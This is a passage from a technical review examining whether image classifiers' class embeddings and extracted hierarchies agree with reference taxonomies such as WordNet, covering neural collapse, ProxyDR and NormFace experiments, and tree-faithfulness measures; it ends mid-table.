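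They also fixed the proxies in each of the three arrangements and trained the rest of the network. Test accuracy was 89.95 per cent with cat and dog on opposite corners, and 91.90 and 92.13 per cent in the two arrangements with them on adjacent corners. So having too few dimensions can create some pressure to keep related classes together. But even in the better arrangements, the cat is exactly as close to one of the vehicles as it is to the dog, because every corner of a square has two equally close neighbours.

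### Neural collapse

The main theoretical argument against expecting a taxonomy comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three families of networks on seven image datasets, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for 300 or 350 passes through the data, continuing long after the networks had labelled practically every training picture correctly. The embeddings of each class shrank towards their prototype, and the proxies lined up with the prototypes. The prototypes approached equal distances from their common centre and equal angles to one another as measured from it.

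The size of the angle follows from a short calculation. Suppose *C* vectors of length one add up to zero, as they do when measured from their centre, and every pair has the same cosine *c*. The squared length of their sum is then

0 = *C* + *C*(*C* − 1)*c*, so *c* = −1/(*C* − 1).

The cosine between any two classes is −0.33 for 4 classes and −0.01 for 100. In this state, a tiger is as far from a lion as it is from a rose. Within each row of the class-distance matrix, the distances from a class to all the others are equal, so the row's Spearman correlation with the tree is undefined.

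This counts against treating a good match as a sign of a good model. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs tended to improve during the same phase of training. A classifier could therefore become more accurate and robust while its class distances lose their order.

Because the penalty treats all wrong classes alike, the arrangement with the lowest penalty also treats all classes alike, provided the vectors have limited length. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews the proofs, many of which use a simplified model that lets every embedding move freely, regardless of the picture it came from. Since that model leaves out the pictures, these proofs show how the labels alone would arrange the classes, but not how strongly similarities between pictures would work against that arrangement.

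Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers traditionally expect collapse:

- the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions
- every class has the same number of examples
- the labels are free of noise, so that very similar embeddings belong to the same class
- training continues well beyond the point where the network makes no errors on its training data

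Many classifiers don't meet all of these conditions. The plankton classes of Kim and colleagues, for example, are very unequal in size. In simplified models, severe imbalance can also distort the distances by making the rare classes merge with each other, an effect known as minority collapse. Two rare species might then look closely related only because both are rare.

The exact outcome also depends on other choices. According to *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026), theoretical results differ with the constraints on the vectors and the assumptions about the embeddings. The training algorithm also matters, according to *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026). *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training doesn't enforce collapse in practice. How close a network comes to collapse depends on the loss function and the length of training.

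Classes tend towards equal spacing even when the conditions don't hold. Wu and Papyan trained language models, which in effect classify each context by the word or word fragment that comes next. The models had 29,233 classes and at most 1,024 dimensions, and none of the four conditions held. The classes were still more evenly spaced in models that were larger and trained for longer.

### Structure that survives collapse

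Real networks don't collapse perfectly, and the variation that remains within each class isn't random. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, into five arbitrary pairs such as "airplane and dog". They trained a network on the five labels until its representations appeared to have collapsed into five points. Each point was in fact two clusters, one for each original class.

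To measure how much information was left, they automatically clustered the embeddings within each pair and used the clusters as new labels. A simple classifier trained on these labels reached over 93 per cent accuracy on the original ten classes, about as good as ordinary training with all ten labels. The separation was still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

The remaining structure also reflected how similar the classes were. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles remained mixed within their group, separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were mixed in the same way.

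These experiments concern differences within a single label, whereas the taxonomy test compares classes with different labels. Another experiment by Yang and colleagues is closer to the test. They split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, giving 20 labels. Early in training, the two halves of each class were close together. By the end, training on separate labels had moved them apart, but they were still closer to each other than to other classes. This is evidence that similarity between pictures can affect the distances between classes even when similar pictures have different labels. Yang and colleagues caution that this effect depends on the network and the training settings. In the experiments with merged classes, for instance, they found the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks.

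A rank correlation can make slight traces of a taxonomy look much larger than they are. Suppose the cosines between 100 classes are all −0.0101, apart from differences in the sixth decimal place that follow the taxonomy. The mean correlation would reach its upper limit, just as it could for a model whose related classes are visibly clustered. If the differences came from noise instead, the mean correlation would be close to 0. Whether they follow the taxonomy or not, differences this small leave the classes practically the same distance apart and would hardly affect which classes the model confuses.

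An ordinary correlation has the same weakness, since multiplying all deviations from the average by a thousand doesn't change it either. Researchers should therefore report both the correlation and how much the distances vary. Wu and Papyan use a standard measure of variation for angles, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

The choice of pictures used to compute the prototypes may also matter. Kim and colleagues use training pictures, where collapse should be strongest. Yang and colleagues cite conflicting findings on whether collapse extends to new pictures, so it would be worth computing the prototypes from held-out pictures as well.

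### The same predictions with different distances

Even without collapse, a classifier's predictions do not determine the distances between its classes. Take any invertible matrix *A*. Replace every embedding *f*(*x*) by *A* *f*(*x*), and every proxy *W_y* by *A*⁻ᵀ*W_y*, where *A*⁻ᵀ is the inverse of *A*, transposed. The new score of class *y*, leaving aside the constant *b_y*, which stays the same, is

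(*A*⁻ᵀ*W_y*) · (*A* *f*(*x*)) = *W_y*ᵀ *A*⁻¹ *A* *f*(*x*) = *W_y* · *f*(*x*).

Every score is unchanged, and so is every prediction and every probability. The angles between the proxies can nevertheless change a great deal. Let *A* stretch the first coordinate of the embeddings by a factor of 10 and leave the second alone. The first coordinate of each proxy then shrinks by the same factor:

| | Before | After |
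|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| cat | (1, −0.2) | (0.1, −0.2) |
| rose | (−1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) |
| cosine, dog and cat | 0.92 | −0.60 |
| cosine, dog and rose | −0.98 | −0.45 |
| straight-line distance, dog and cat | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| straight-line distance, dog and rose | 2.01 | 0.28 |

Before the change, the dog proxy is closer to the cat proxy than to the rose proxy. Afterwards it is closer to the rose proxy by either measure of distance, so the same classifier passes the triplet test before the change and fails it after. The prototypes move the opposite way because the change stretches the embeddings rather than shrinking them. If the prototypes start at the same points as the proxies, their dog-cat cosine rises from 0.92 to 0.999, so they still pass.

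When there are at least as many dimensions as classes, a suitable matrix *A* can move the proxies almost anywhere. The only condition is that no proxy is a linear combination of the others, before or after the move. The proxies could therefore match the tree perfectly or contradict it without any change in the network's output.

Two such networks make the same mistakes on the same pictures, so they are equally reliable, yet one passes the test and the other fails. If agreement with a taxonomy does predict reliability, it must be because ordinary training tends to produce some of these equivalent networks and not others.

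In the model of Saxe and colleagues, the middle layer is determined only up to an invertible matrix, but small starting weights make this matrix close to a rotation, and rotations leave all distances unchanged. Networks that started from different small weights ended up with nearly identical similarities between items, while networks that started from large weights learned the same task but ended up with different similarities.

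Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a similar dependence in the simple linear models behind some recommendation systems. These models multiply a vector for each user by a vector for each item, such as a film. Training usually penalizes large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, each coordinate can be rescaled freely, and the cosine similarities between items become arbitrary. In one case, one allowed scaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero.

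If the penalty applies to each set separately, the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues point out that these cosines don't necessarily reflect meaning best. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers can have different penalties.

### Why normalised embeddings escape the rescaling

The argument fails for a network that rescales its embeddings and proxies to length one during training. Stretching a coordinate changes the lengths of the vectors, and rescaling them to one then changes the scores. Changing the angle between two proxies would also change the output. If a picture's embedding lies exactly on the dog proxy, for example, its score for "cat" is the cosine between the dog and cat proxies.

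*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) makes this case in reply to Steck and colleagues, who had themselves suggested training on cosines as a remedy. Normalising only after training doesn't help, because the cosines in the table above already ignore length and still change.

Bouhsine's proof has a gap, however. It fixes the length of only one set of vectors, and a matrix can preserve those lengths by stretching one coordinate and shrinking another. For example, it can move two proxies from (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) to (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32). Both still have length one, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. Normalising the embeddings as well closes this gap if they point in enough different directions. The only matrices that keep all their lengths at one are then rotations and reflections, which don't affect the distances.

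A normalised network can still undergo neural collapse. Jiang and colleagues proved that when the number of classes exceeds the number of dimensions by at most one, the best arrangement in their limiting case again places all classes at equal distances from one another.

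## Experiments that varied how the classifier was trained

In theory, a classifier can agree with a taxonomy to almost any degree, so finding out what ordinary training produces requires experiments. Kim and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on the same pictures, using networks from the mid-2010s that are small by today's standards.

Kim's doctoral thesis, *On the Significance of Distance in Machine Learning* (2023), includes the study as a preprint. *ProxyDR*, a 2024 workshop paper by Kim, Choi and colleagues, evidently grew out of the same experiments, since its code, which Kim published under the user name hjk92g, lists the same datasets, models and training options. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments in full.

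### The design

The five datasets differ a great deal in size and balance:

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Pictures per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroS | plankton, 5 to 50 µm | 109 | 1 to 456 |
| MicroL | plankton, 35 to 500 µm | 102 | 2 to 613 |
| MesoZ | plankton, 180 to 2,000 µm | 52 | 3 to 486 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects, scenes | 100 | 600 |
| NABirds | North American birds | 555 | 13 to 120 |

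The taxonomy for the living plankton is biological, and the one for the birds comes from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology.

Every network that Kim and colleagues trained had already learned to classify ImageNet pictures. They used Inception v3 for the plankton and ResNet-50 for the other two datasets. ImageNet contains hundreds of animal classes, including many birds, so some of the order among the new classes may come from this earlier training.

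They compared four types of model:

- **Softmax** is the ordinary classifier, which does not rescale its vectors.
- **NormFace** rescales embeddings and proxies to length one and scores each class by the angle between them.
- **ProxyDR**, their own proposal, also rescales the vectors but scores classes by ratios of distances.
- **The CORR loss** pulls each embedding towards a fixed proxy, whose position comes from the taxonomy.

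NormFace and ProxyDR each had several training options. In standard training, the proxies are learned along with the rest of the network. For each small batch of pictures, the exponential moving average (EMA) option instead moves a proxy a thousandth of the way towards the average embedding of its class in that batch. The dynamic option adjusts a scale factor that controls how sharply the probabilities respond to distance. The multidimensional scaling (MDS) option fixes the proxies before training at positions computed from the taxonomy. Some runs combined the dynamic option with EMA or MDS.

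Kim and colleagues trained the classifier for 50 epochs (passes through the training pictures) on the plankton dataset and 100 on the others. They ran every setting five times with different random seeds, which also changed how they divided the pictures. From each run they kept the version of the classifier with the highest accuracy on a separate set of validation pictures.

### What an untrained network scores

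As baselines, Kim and colleagues computed prototypes from a ResNet-50 with random weights, from the pixels themselves, and from a ResNet-50 that had learned ImageNet but not the new classes. The mean correlations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were:

| Source of the prototypes | CIFAR-100 | NABirds |
|---|---|---|
| random weights | 0.284 ± 0.030 | 0.109 ± 0.084 |
| raw pixels | 0.341 ± 0.035 | 0.174 ± 0.006 |
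| normalised pixels | 0.261 ± 0.042 | 0.237 ± 0.004 |
| ImageNet weights | 0.382 ± 0.012 | 0.265 ± 0.035 |

A prototype made from raw pixels is the average of hundreds of photographs of a class, a blur that shows little more than typical colours and a rough layout of light and dark. That is apparently enough to score 0.34 on CIFAR-100, perhaps because fish and whales tend to appear against blue and household objects against plain backgrounds.

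Kim and colleagues conclude that random networks have "some degree of semantic understanding". The table gives little support for this, because the random network never scores clearly higher than the pixels it receives as input. On NABirds, its average score is below both pixel scores.

They suggest two explanations for the random network's score. One is that its design makes it respond similarly to an object wherever it appears in the picture, so its outputs may weakly reflect visual similarity. The other is that random linear projections roughly preserve distances (the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma). If a random network does something similar, it preserves whatever structure the pixels already have. The second explanation fits the figures better.

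In the thesis, Kim found that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs preserve the distances between raw inputs more closely than ordinarily trained networks do. More of their agreement with the taxonomy could therefore come from colour and background.

### What a score of 0.4 means

After one epoch on the new classes, the prototypes already scored around 0.4 on both CIFAR-100 and NABirds. Kim and colleagues call this surprisingly high for nearly untrained networks, but how impressive it is depends on the dataset.

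On CIFAR-100, 0.4 is only 0.06 above the score for raw pixels and 0.02 above the score for the ImageNet weights. Using what appears to be the paper's method, the highest possible score is 0.858, so 0.4 is about 11 per cent of the way from raw pixels to a perfect match. The score is also well below the 0.70 expected of a model that only separates animals from everything else. A network could therefore score 0.4 by partly separating animals from everything else, without making any finer distinctions.

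On NABirds, the same score of 0.4 is 0.16 above the better of the two pixel baselines. All the classes are birds, so the division between animals and objects can't contribute to it. The score is better evidence here that the network has learned something about how the classes are related, although it may have learned much of this from ImageNet.

Later work with a different measure also found some agreement before training, but a much larger gain from it. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, studied CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They represented each WordNet category by the average embedding of its pictures. For a category such as "dog", they found the similarity between "dog" and its least similar subcategory, with an allowance for outliers. They then counted how many categories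 outside this branch, such as "cat" or "lamp", were at least as similar to "dog". The percentage of such violations is 0 for a perfect match. They also computed it after shuffling the hierarchy:

| Source of the embeddings | Violations (%) | With shuffled hierarchy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| unrelated random vectors | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| raw pixels | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| image network with random weights | 27.9 | 56.8 |
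| trained CLIP | 3.0 | 32.9 |

The random network again does no better than raw pixels, and both have about half as many violations as with a shuffled hierarchy. Trained CLIP has less than a tenth as many. Nguyen and colleagues also tested CLIP's text network with random weights and found far more violations than in the image network. This makes sense if the early agreement comes from the pictures, since the spelling of "dog" doesn't resemble that of "wolf".

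The larger gain from training is compatible with the small one on CIFAR-100. The measures differ, and CLIP was trained on captions that may describe the same picture as "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so its training data contain some of the hierarchy. The CIFAR-100 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, much smaller than those ResNet-50 was trained on, which probably lowered the score of the ImageNet weights.

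### Why ProxyDR may match better than NormFace

NormFace and ProxyDR were about equally accurate on most datasets. But when training did not use the taxonomy, ProxyDR had the higher mean correlation, except with the EMA option. The way a model turns distances into probabilities can therefore change how well it agrees with the taxonomy while hardly affecting its accuracy.

Let *d_y* be the straight-line distance from a picture's embedding to the proxy of class *y*, and *s* the scale factor, which is 10 in standard training. The probability of class *y* is proportional to

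exp(−*s* *d_y*² / 2) in NormFace, and 1 / *d_y*^*s* in ProxyDR.

*Distance-Ratio-Based Formulation for Metric Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Kim, Parviainen and Malde, introduced the second formula. The difference is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose the embedding of a dog picture lies exactly on the dog proxy. The probability of "dog" then depends on the angle between the dog and cat proxies:

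| Angle between proxies | NormFace | ProxyDR |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.79 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.993 | 1 |
| 90° | 0.99995 | 1 |

NormFace can reduce its penalty by moving the cat proxy away, even though the picture is already in the best place for a dog. This move doesn't reduce ProxyDR's penalty. Even if the picture is only half as far from the dog proxy as from the cat proxy, ProxyDR gives odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, for dog, however far apart the two proxies are.

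Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why ProxyDR agrees better with the taxonomy. NormFace may push all classes apart, including similar ones, while ProxyDR can leave similar classes close together. They did not test this hypothesis, but ProxyDR did lose its consistent advantage with the EMA option, where proxies follow the average embeddings and the penalty no longer pushes them directly. This is only weak support, because the penalty still affects the embeddings. Measuring how far apart similar classes end up under each formula would test the hypothesis more directly.

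For ProxyDR, agreement also tended to be higher with a dynamic scale than with a fixed one. So even for one type of model, the score depends on a setting unrelated to the taxonomy.

### When proxies and prototypes disagree

After the first epoch, the prototypes scored about 0.4 and the proxies scored much lower. The prototypes start with structure from the images and the ImageNet weights, while the proxies start at random positions and acquire it only through training. The gap narrowed as training continued. Early in training, the same network could therefore appear to match the taxonomy fairly well or hardly at all, depending on which class representative was used to test it.

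A class's embeddings need not converge on its proxy, even after long training. In NormFace with a scale factor of 2 and two proxies at (0, 1) and (1, 0), an embedding on the first proxy gets a probability of 0.88 for the first class. At (−0.71, 0.71), which is 45 degrees further from the second proxy, the probability rises to 0.94. Training therefore pushes the embeddings of pictures past their own proxy.

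With ProxyDR, the probability of a class is highest at its proxy. However, in *Distance-Ratio-Based Formulation for Metric Learning*, Kim, Parviainen and Malde speculate that the average embedding is not the best point to represent a class under this formula.

Prototypes have a more sensible order at the start, so Kim and colleagues propose using them as the proxies' initial positions. This might speed up the first epochs. It would also raise the proxies' agreement with the taxonomy before any training, so testers would need to compare the final score with the initial one.

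### Agreement over the course of training

Agreement and accuracy often peaked at different epochs. With the dynamic option, ProxyDR's prototype correlation began to rise after 20 to 40 epochs and was highest near the end of training, at about 100 epochs. The accuracy curves looked similar with and without this option.

In NormFace runs with the dynamic option, accuracy on both CIFAR-100 and NABirds fell after a certain point while the mean correlation with the taxonomy continued to rise. This is only one training option, but it shows that closer agreement with the taxonomy doesn't guarantee a more accurate model.

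The timing also affects the published comparisons. Kim and colleagues kept the most accurate version from each run, so their agreement scores are not the highest each model reached.

Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, trained six networks from scratch, so earlier training could not contribute to any agreement with WordNet. They trained each network for 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, and repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100. After each epoch, they compared the cosine similarities between proxies with similarities in WordNet.

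Agreement rose fastest in roughly the first 25 epochs, then dipped slightly and levelled off, while accuracy continued to improve substantially for 50 to 100 epochs. After only 5 epochs, the proxies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, formed two large blocks, animals and artifacts. This fits Saxe and colleagues' theory, which predicts that networks learn broad distinctions first. SwinV2, a transformer that compares all parts of a picture or region with each other, developed the same pattern more slowly.

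Filus and Żarski suggest that the later dip may occur because the networks learn relations that WordNet doesn't capture, or because they separate very similar classes to confuse them less. In their networks, the most similar proxies did move apart after the early peak. Neural collapse would also push them apart.

Their score is a plain cosine similarity between two tables of numbers from 0 to 1, so even unrelated tables can get a high score. If the entries in both tables were independent and spread evenly over that range, the expected score would be about 0.75. Changes in the score are therefore more informative than its level. Still, four of the networks had almost the same accuracy but different levels of agreement, as did NormFace and ProxyDR.

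### Training on the taxonomy itself

The MDS option shows how well a model can match the taxonomy when its proxies are set from the taxonomy before training. Kim and colleagues converted each tree distance *d* into a target distance of √2 · *d*/(1 + *d*) and positioned the proxies so that the distances between them were as close as possible to these targets. In CIFAR-100, the targets correspond to an angle of about 56 degrees between classes 2 steps apart in the tree and about 78 degrees between classes 8 steps apart. They then kept the proxies fixed while training the rest of the network.

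These fixed proxies had a mean correlation of 0.858 on CIFAR-100, which is almost certainly a perfect match apart from ties. On the plankton datasets they scored 0.931, 0.954 and 0.978 with all classes, and slightly lower with only the living classes. On NABirds they scored only 0.448, which Kim and colleagues attribute to fitting 555 classes into 128 dimensions.

Having too few dimensions needn't lower a rank correlation this much, because the broadest distinctions can survive. The conversion formula probably lowered it further by squeezing the larger distances together. The target cosines for 6 and 8 steps, 0.27 and 0.21, differ by about 0.06, while cosines between random directions in 128 dimensions typically vary by about 0.09. Optimising the positions reduces this variation but can't remove it with so many classes, and as a result many distant pairs probably end up in the wrong order.

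A proxy score from this kind of training doesn't measure what the network has learned, because training doesn't change it. The prototypes are more informative. Using the taxonomy greatly raised their agreement with it for both NormFace and ProxyDR, except for ProxyDR on NABirds. There, the network had little to gain from the poorly fitting proxies.

The CORR loss usually produced the highest agreement between prototypes and taxonomy. Its penalty for a picture is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the picture's embedding and the fixed proxy of the correct class. Models trained with CORR had top-1 accuracy (the share of pictures for which the first guess is right) comparable to that of the other models trained on the taxonomy. But their top-5 accuracy (the share for which the right class is among the first five guesses) was low on all five datasets, and below the softmax classifier's on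 all but NABirds. NormFace and ProxyDR also lost top-5 accuracy when they used the taxonomy.

The structure of CIFAR-100 suggests why, since its smallest groups have exactly five classes each. If an image's embedding lands on the tiger proxy, the model's top five guesses will be tiger, bear, leopard, lion and wolf. If the image actually shows a raccoon, which belongs to a different group, all five will be wrong. A model whose class distances were freer to follow visual resemblance might have included raccoon among the five.

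Training on the taxonomy made the top five guesses more likely to come from one branch, which improves some hierarchical scores almost automatically. The average tree distance between the correct class and the top five guesses fell on all datasets. On CIFAR-100, however, training on the taxonomy made no noticeable difference to the average distance of the first guess, which is the one a user would normally act on.

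### Agreement and accuracy across the runs

Kim and colleagues also checked whether models with higher agreement performed better. For each dataset, they correlated the agreement of the proxies with other measures, leaving out the softmax classifier. The p-values correspond to 65 models per dataset, or 13 settings with five runs each. The rank correlations fell in these ranges:

| Measure | Lowest and highest across the five datasets |
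|---|---|
| top-1 accuracy | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| top-5 accuracy | −0.57 to −0.14 |
| average tree distance of the first guess | −0.43 to −0.18 |
| average tree distance of the top five guesses | −0.90 to −0.70 |

Lower tree distances are better, so negative values in the last two rows count in favour of agreement. The link with top-1 accuracy is weak, and none of the five correlations met the significance threshold of 0.01. Prototypes gave similar results for both kinds of accuracy.

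Agreement also predicted the tree distance between the first guess and the correct class less well than ordinary accuracy did. On CIFAR-100 and NABirds, top-1 accuracy had a correlation of −0.95 with this distance, partly because the average counts every correct answer as a distance of zero.

The strong correlations in the last row are hard to interpret because 25 of the 65 models were trained using the taxonomy, which alone would give them both higher agreement and closer guesses. The five runs of each setting are also too similar to count as independent evidence. Researchers would have to analyse the other 40 models separately to find out whether agreement that arises without the taxonomy is correlated with closer guesses.

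## Trees extracted from trained models and compared with reference taxonomies

Kim and colleagues used the mean correlation to measure how well a model agreed with a taxonomy overall, but they could not use it to identify which classes the model had misplaced. To find those classes, researchers can extract a tree from the model's distances and compare it with the reference taxonomy branch by branch.

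### Building and naming the tree

The usual method, agglomerative clustering, starts from one vector per class, either a prototype or a proxy. It merges the two closest classes into a group, measures how far this group is from everything else, and repeats with the closest remaining pair until one group is left. Each merge becomes an inner node of the tree.

Here are some invented cosine distances for five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10:

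| | dog | bird | airplane | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| dog | | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| bird | | | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| airplane | | | | 0.4 |

Cat and dog merge first, at a distance of 0.2, followed by airplane and ship, at 0.4. The bird's place depends on the linkage rule, which defines the distance to a group. Average linkage uses the mean distance to the group's members, which is 0.55 for cat and dog and 0.625 for airplane and ship, so the bird joins the animals. Single linkage uses the distance to the nearest member, which is 0.5 for the animals and 0.45 for the vehicles, so the bird joins the vehicles. The same model can therefore produce a tree that matches WordNet's placement of birds or one that doesn't, depending on the linkage rule.

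Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) introduced Neural-Backed Decision Trees in *NBDT*. They cluster a classifier's proxies and name each resulting inner node after the lowest common ancestor of its classes in WordNet. This name is always correct but may be too general to be informative.

Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) use a different method in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*. A vision-language model, such as CLIP, has one encoder for pictures and another for text, and places both kinds of embedding in the same space. To name a node, the researchers average the vectors of its two branches and find the WordNet entry whose text embedding is closest to that average. They use each name only once, so some nodes get a name that isn't the closest match.

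When they applied this to SigLIP, a vision-language model, using only pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, bird and deer ended up in one group named "avifaunal", which means "relating to the birds of a region". The method of Wan and colleagues would name the same group "vertebrate", which would not seem odd. The grouping departs from zoology, since deer should join the other mammals before joining the birds. One possible reason is that people tend to photograph both birds and deer outdoors, among grass and trees.

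The name given to a group of classes is only a guess about what they have in common. Wan and colleagues tested such guesses with pictures of classes the network had not been trained on. At a node that seemed to separate animals from vehicles, 80 to 95 per cent of pictures of unfamiliar animals and vehicles were sent down the expected branch. But 88 per cent of seashore photographs, which needn't contain any vehicle, were sent to a group of vehicles that the network evidently associated with blue surroundings.

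### What a binary tree distorts

Hierarchical linkage clustering merges two groups at a time, so every inner node of the tree has exactly two branches. Dreveton, Grossglauser and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics*. The method can't reproduce a taxonomy with wider branching, and it returns a hierarchy even if the data contain none. For a fully collapsed classifier, with all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 equally far apart, the right tree would be a star with every class directly under the root. Clustering would turn tiny random differences into 99 nested groups.

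A binary tree also adds groups even when the model matches the taxonomy perfectly. The CIFAR-100 taxonomy has 20 groups of five classes. A binary tree needs three additional inner nodes to split each group, so at least 60 of its 99 inner nodes would correspond to nothing in the taxonomy.

Dreveton and colleagues propose pruning the tree after building it. They keep a group only if every two members are more similar to each other than either is to any class outside the group. In the example above, the group of bird, cat and dog fails because the bird is closer to the airplane than to the cat. The group of bird, airplane and ship fails because the bird is closer to the cat than to the ship. After pruning, both linkage rules give the same tree, with the bird on its own directly under the root.

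Single, average and complete linkage (which measures the distance between two groups by their most distant members) provably lead to the same pruned tree. Ward's linkage, which merges the groups that add least to the spread within groups, lacks this guarantee. *HCL-FF* (2026) still uses Ward's linkage to build a hierarchy from a classifier's proxies, and then uses that hierarchy in training.

An ordinary tree gives each class only one parent, and pruning doesn't help when a class belongs in two places. In *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, Kang and Lin (2021) give the example of a cat, which resembles a dog in some ways and a tiger in others. Their method lets a class appear in several groups if the user wants this. It also merges three or more classes at once when all of them are similar enough.

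Kang and Lin build their trees from confusion matrices rather than distances, which can produce a very different tree. Wan and colleagues clustered the proxies of ResNet10, a small network with 93.64 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and found airplane, cat and frog in one group. They attributed this to the network's accuracy, which was 4 points lower than that of a larger network with a more sensible tree. Kang and Lin analysed a ResNet10 with exactly the same accuracy, probably the same network, and got a tree that matched WordNet except for the positions of bird and frog. The network's errors therefore grouped the classes fairly sensibly even though its proxies didn't, so low accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

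### Whether the tree describes the model's decisions

Wan and colleagues checked how well an extracted tree represents a network by using the tree to classify pictures. They start at the root, compare each picture's embedding with the vectors of the two branches, follow the more similar one, and repeat until they reach a class. If the tree captures how the network separates the classes, its classifications should be about as accurate as the network's.

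A tree can misclassify a picture even when its groups look sensible. The vector of a branch is the average of the proxies below it, so its score is the average of those classes' scores. Suppose a picture of a bird against the sky scores 6 for bird, 5 for airplane, 3 for ship, 1 for cat and 0 for dog. The ordinary classifier correctly chooses bird. In a tree that first separates animals from vehicles, the animals average 2.3 and the vehicles 4, so the tree sends the picture to the vehicles and labels it an airplane.

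Wan and colleagues found that this made little difference with ten classes but a large one with more. These are their results for ResNet18, without any retraining:

| Dataset | Classes | Network accuracy (%) | Tree accuracy (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97 | 94.32 | 99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92 | 57.63 | 76 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13 | 39.57 | 62 |

Retraining the network with an extra penalty for errors made by the tree closed most of the gap, raising tree accuracy to 74.29 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 61.60 per cent on TinyImageNet. With a more forgiving version of the procedure, which weighs all paths, a tree built from the network's own proxies reached 77.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.1 per cent for the WordNet tree. The network's own hierarchy was therefore more useful for classification, although it agreed less with WordNet.

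Schwalbe and colleagues adopted the ratio in the table as their measure of faithfulness, crediting Wan and colleagues with the idea. They tested 13 vision-language models on four datasets, including CUB, a collection of pictures of 200 bird species. The averages were:

| Dataset | Classes | Greatest depth of the tree | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.3 | 87 | 94 |
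| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20.7 | 63 | 55 |
| CUB | 200 | 25.0 | 49 | 37 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 51 | 68 | 26 |

The depths help explain the decline. A balanced binary tree could hold 1,000 classes within 10 levels, so these trees are very lopsided, and some classes are reached only after many decisions. If each decision were right 97 per cent of the time, 20 in a row would all be right only 54 per cent of the time.

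Low faithfulness doesn't prove that the groups are wrong, because averaging can cause wrong turns even in a sensible tree. High faithfulness isn't conclusive either, because the ratio compares two accuracies, not individual predictions. But with 1,000 classes, the tree clearly doesn't describe how the model classifies pictures, so its agreement or disagreement with WordNet is weak evidence about the model's decisions.

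Schwalbe and colleagues suggest stopping early when neither branch is similar enough to the picture, and giving the broader category as the answer. A user might then see "vehicle", for instance, instead of the wrong kind of vehicle. On the larger datasets, stopping early brought the answers closer to the last correct node on the path.

### Comparing the branches

*Reconstructing Cell Lineage Trees from Phenotypic Features with Metric Learning* (2025) uses two common scores for comparing trees, the Robinson-Foulds distance and the quartet distance. Removing any inner branch of a tree splits the classes into two sets, and the Robinson-Foulds distance counts the splits that occur in only one of the two trees. The quartet distance is the share of all sets of four classes that the two trees pair up differently.

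In their standard form, both scores ignore the position of the root, which is a serious drawback for a taxonomy test. In the five-class example, one linkage rule groups the bird with the animals and the other groups it with the vehicles. Yet both trees have the same two splits, one separating cat and dog from the rest and the other separating airplane and ship from the rest, so both distances between the trees are zero. A score that compares the groups below each node would detect the difference.

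Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues (2023) proposed a score that does depend on the root in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*. They compare statements such as "a German shepherd is a dog", each of which corresponds to an edge of the tree. If *E* is the set of edges in the extracted tree and *T* the set in WordNet, the semantic adequacy of the model is

2|*E* ∩ *T*| / (|*E*| + |*T*|).

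This is an F-score, which is high only if most extracted edges are correct and most edges in WordNet are found. The direct version accepts only a class's immediate parent in WordNet, while the transitive version accepts any ancestor. The direct version rejects the example above because WordNet has "shepherd dog" between the two.

Their class vectors come from a graph of the network's neurons and are neither prototypes nor ordinary proxies. They correlate the neurons' activity over a set of test pictures, connect neurons whose correlation exceeds 0.3, and use one of two standard algorithms, FastRP or Node2Vec, to turn each neuron's position in the graph into a vector. They then cluster the vectors, match the clusters to WordNet categories as well as possible, and delete the clusters that have no match, which removes many of the superfluous nodes of a binary tree.

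Horta and colleagues used VGG-16 and ResNet-152, designs from the mid-2010s, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also trained a hierarchy-aware ResNet-152, with extra branches that had to predict broader categories, a design they adapted from Alsallakh and colleagues. The best scores on ImageNet, with the transitive version first and the direct version second, were:

| Network | FastRP | Node2Vec |
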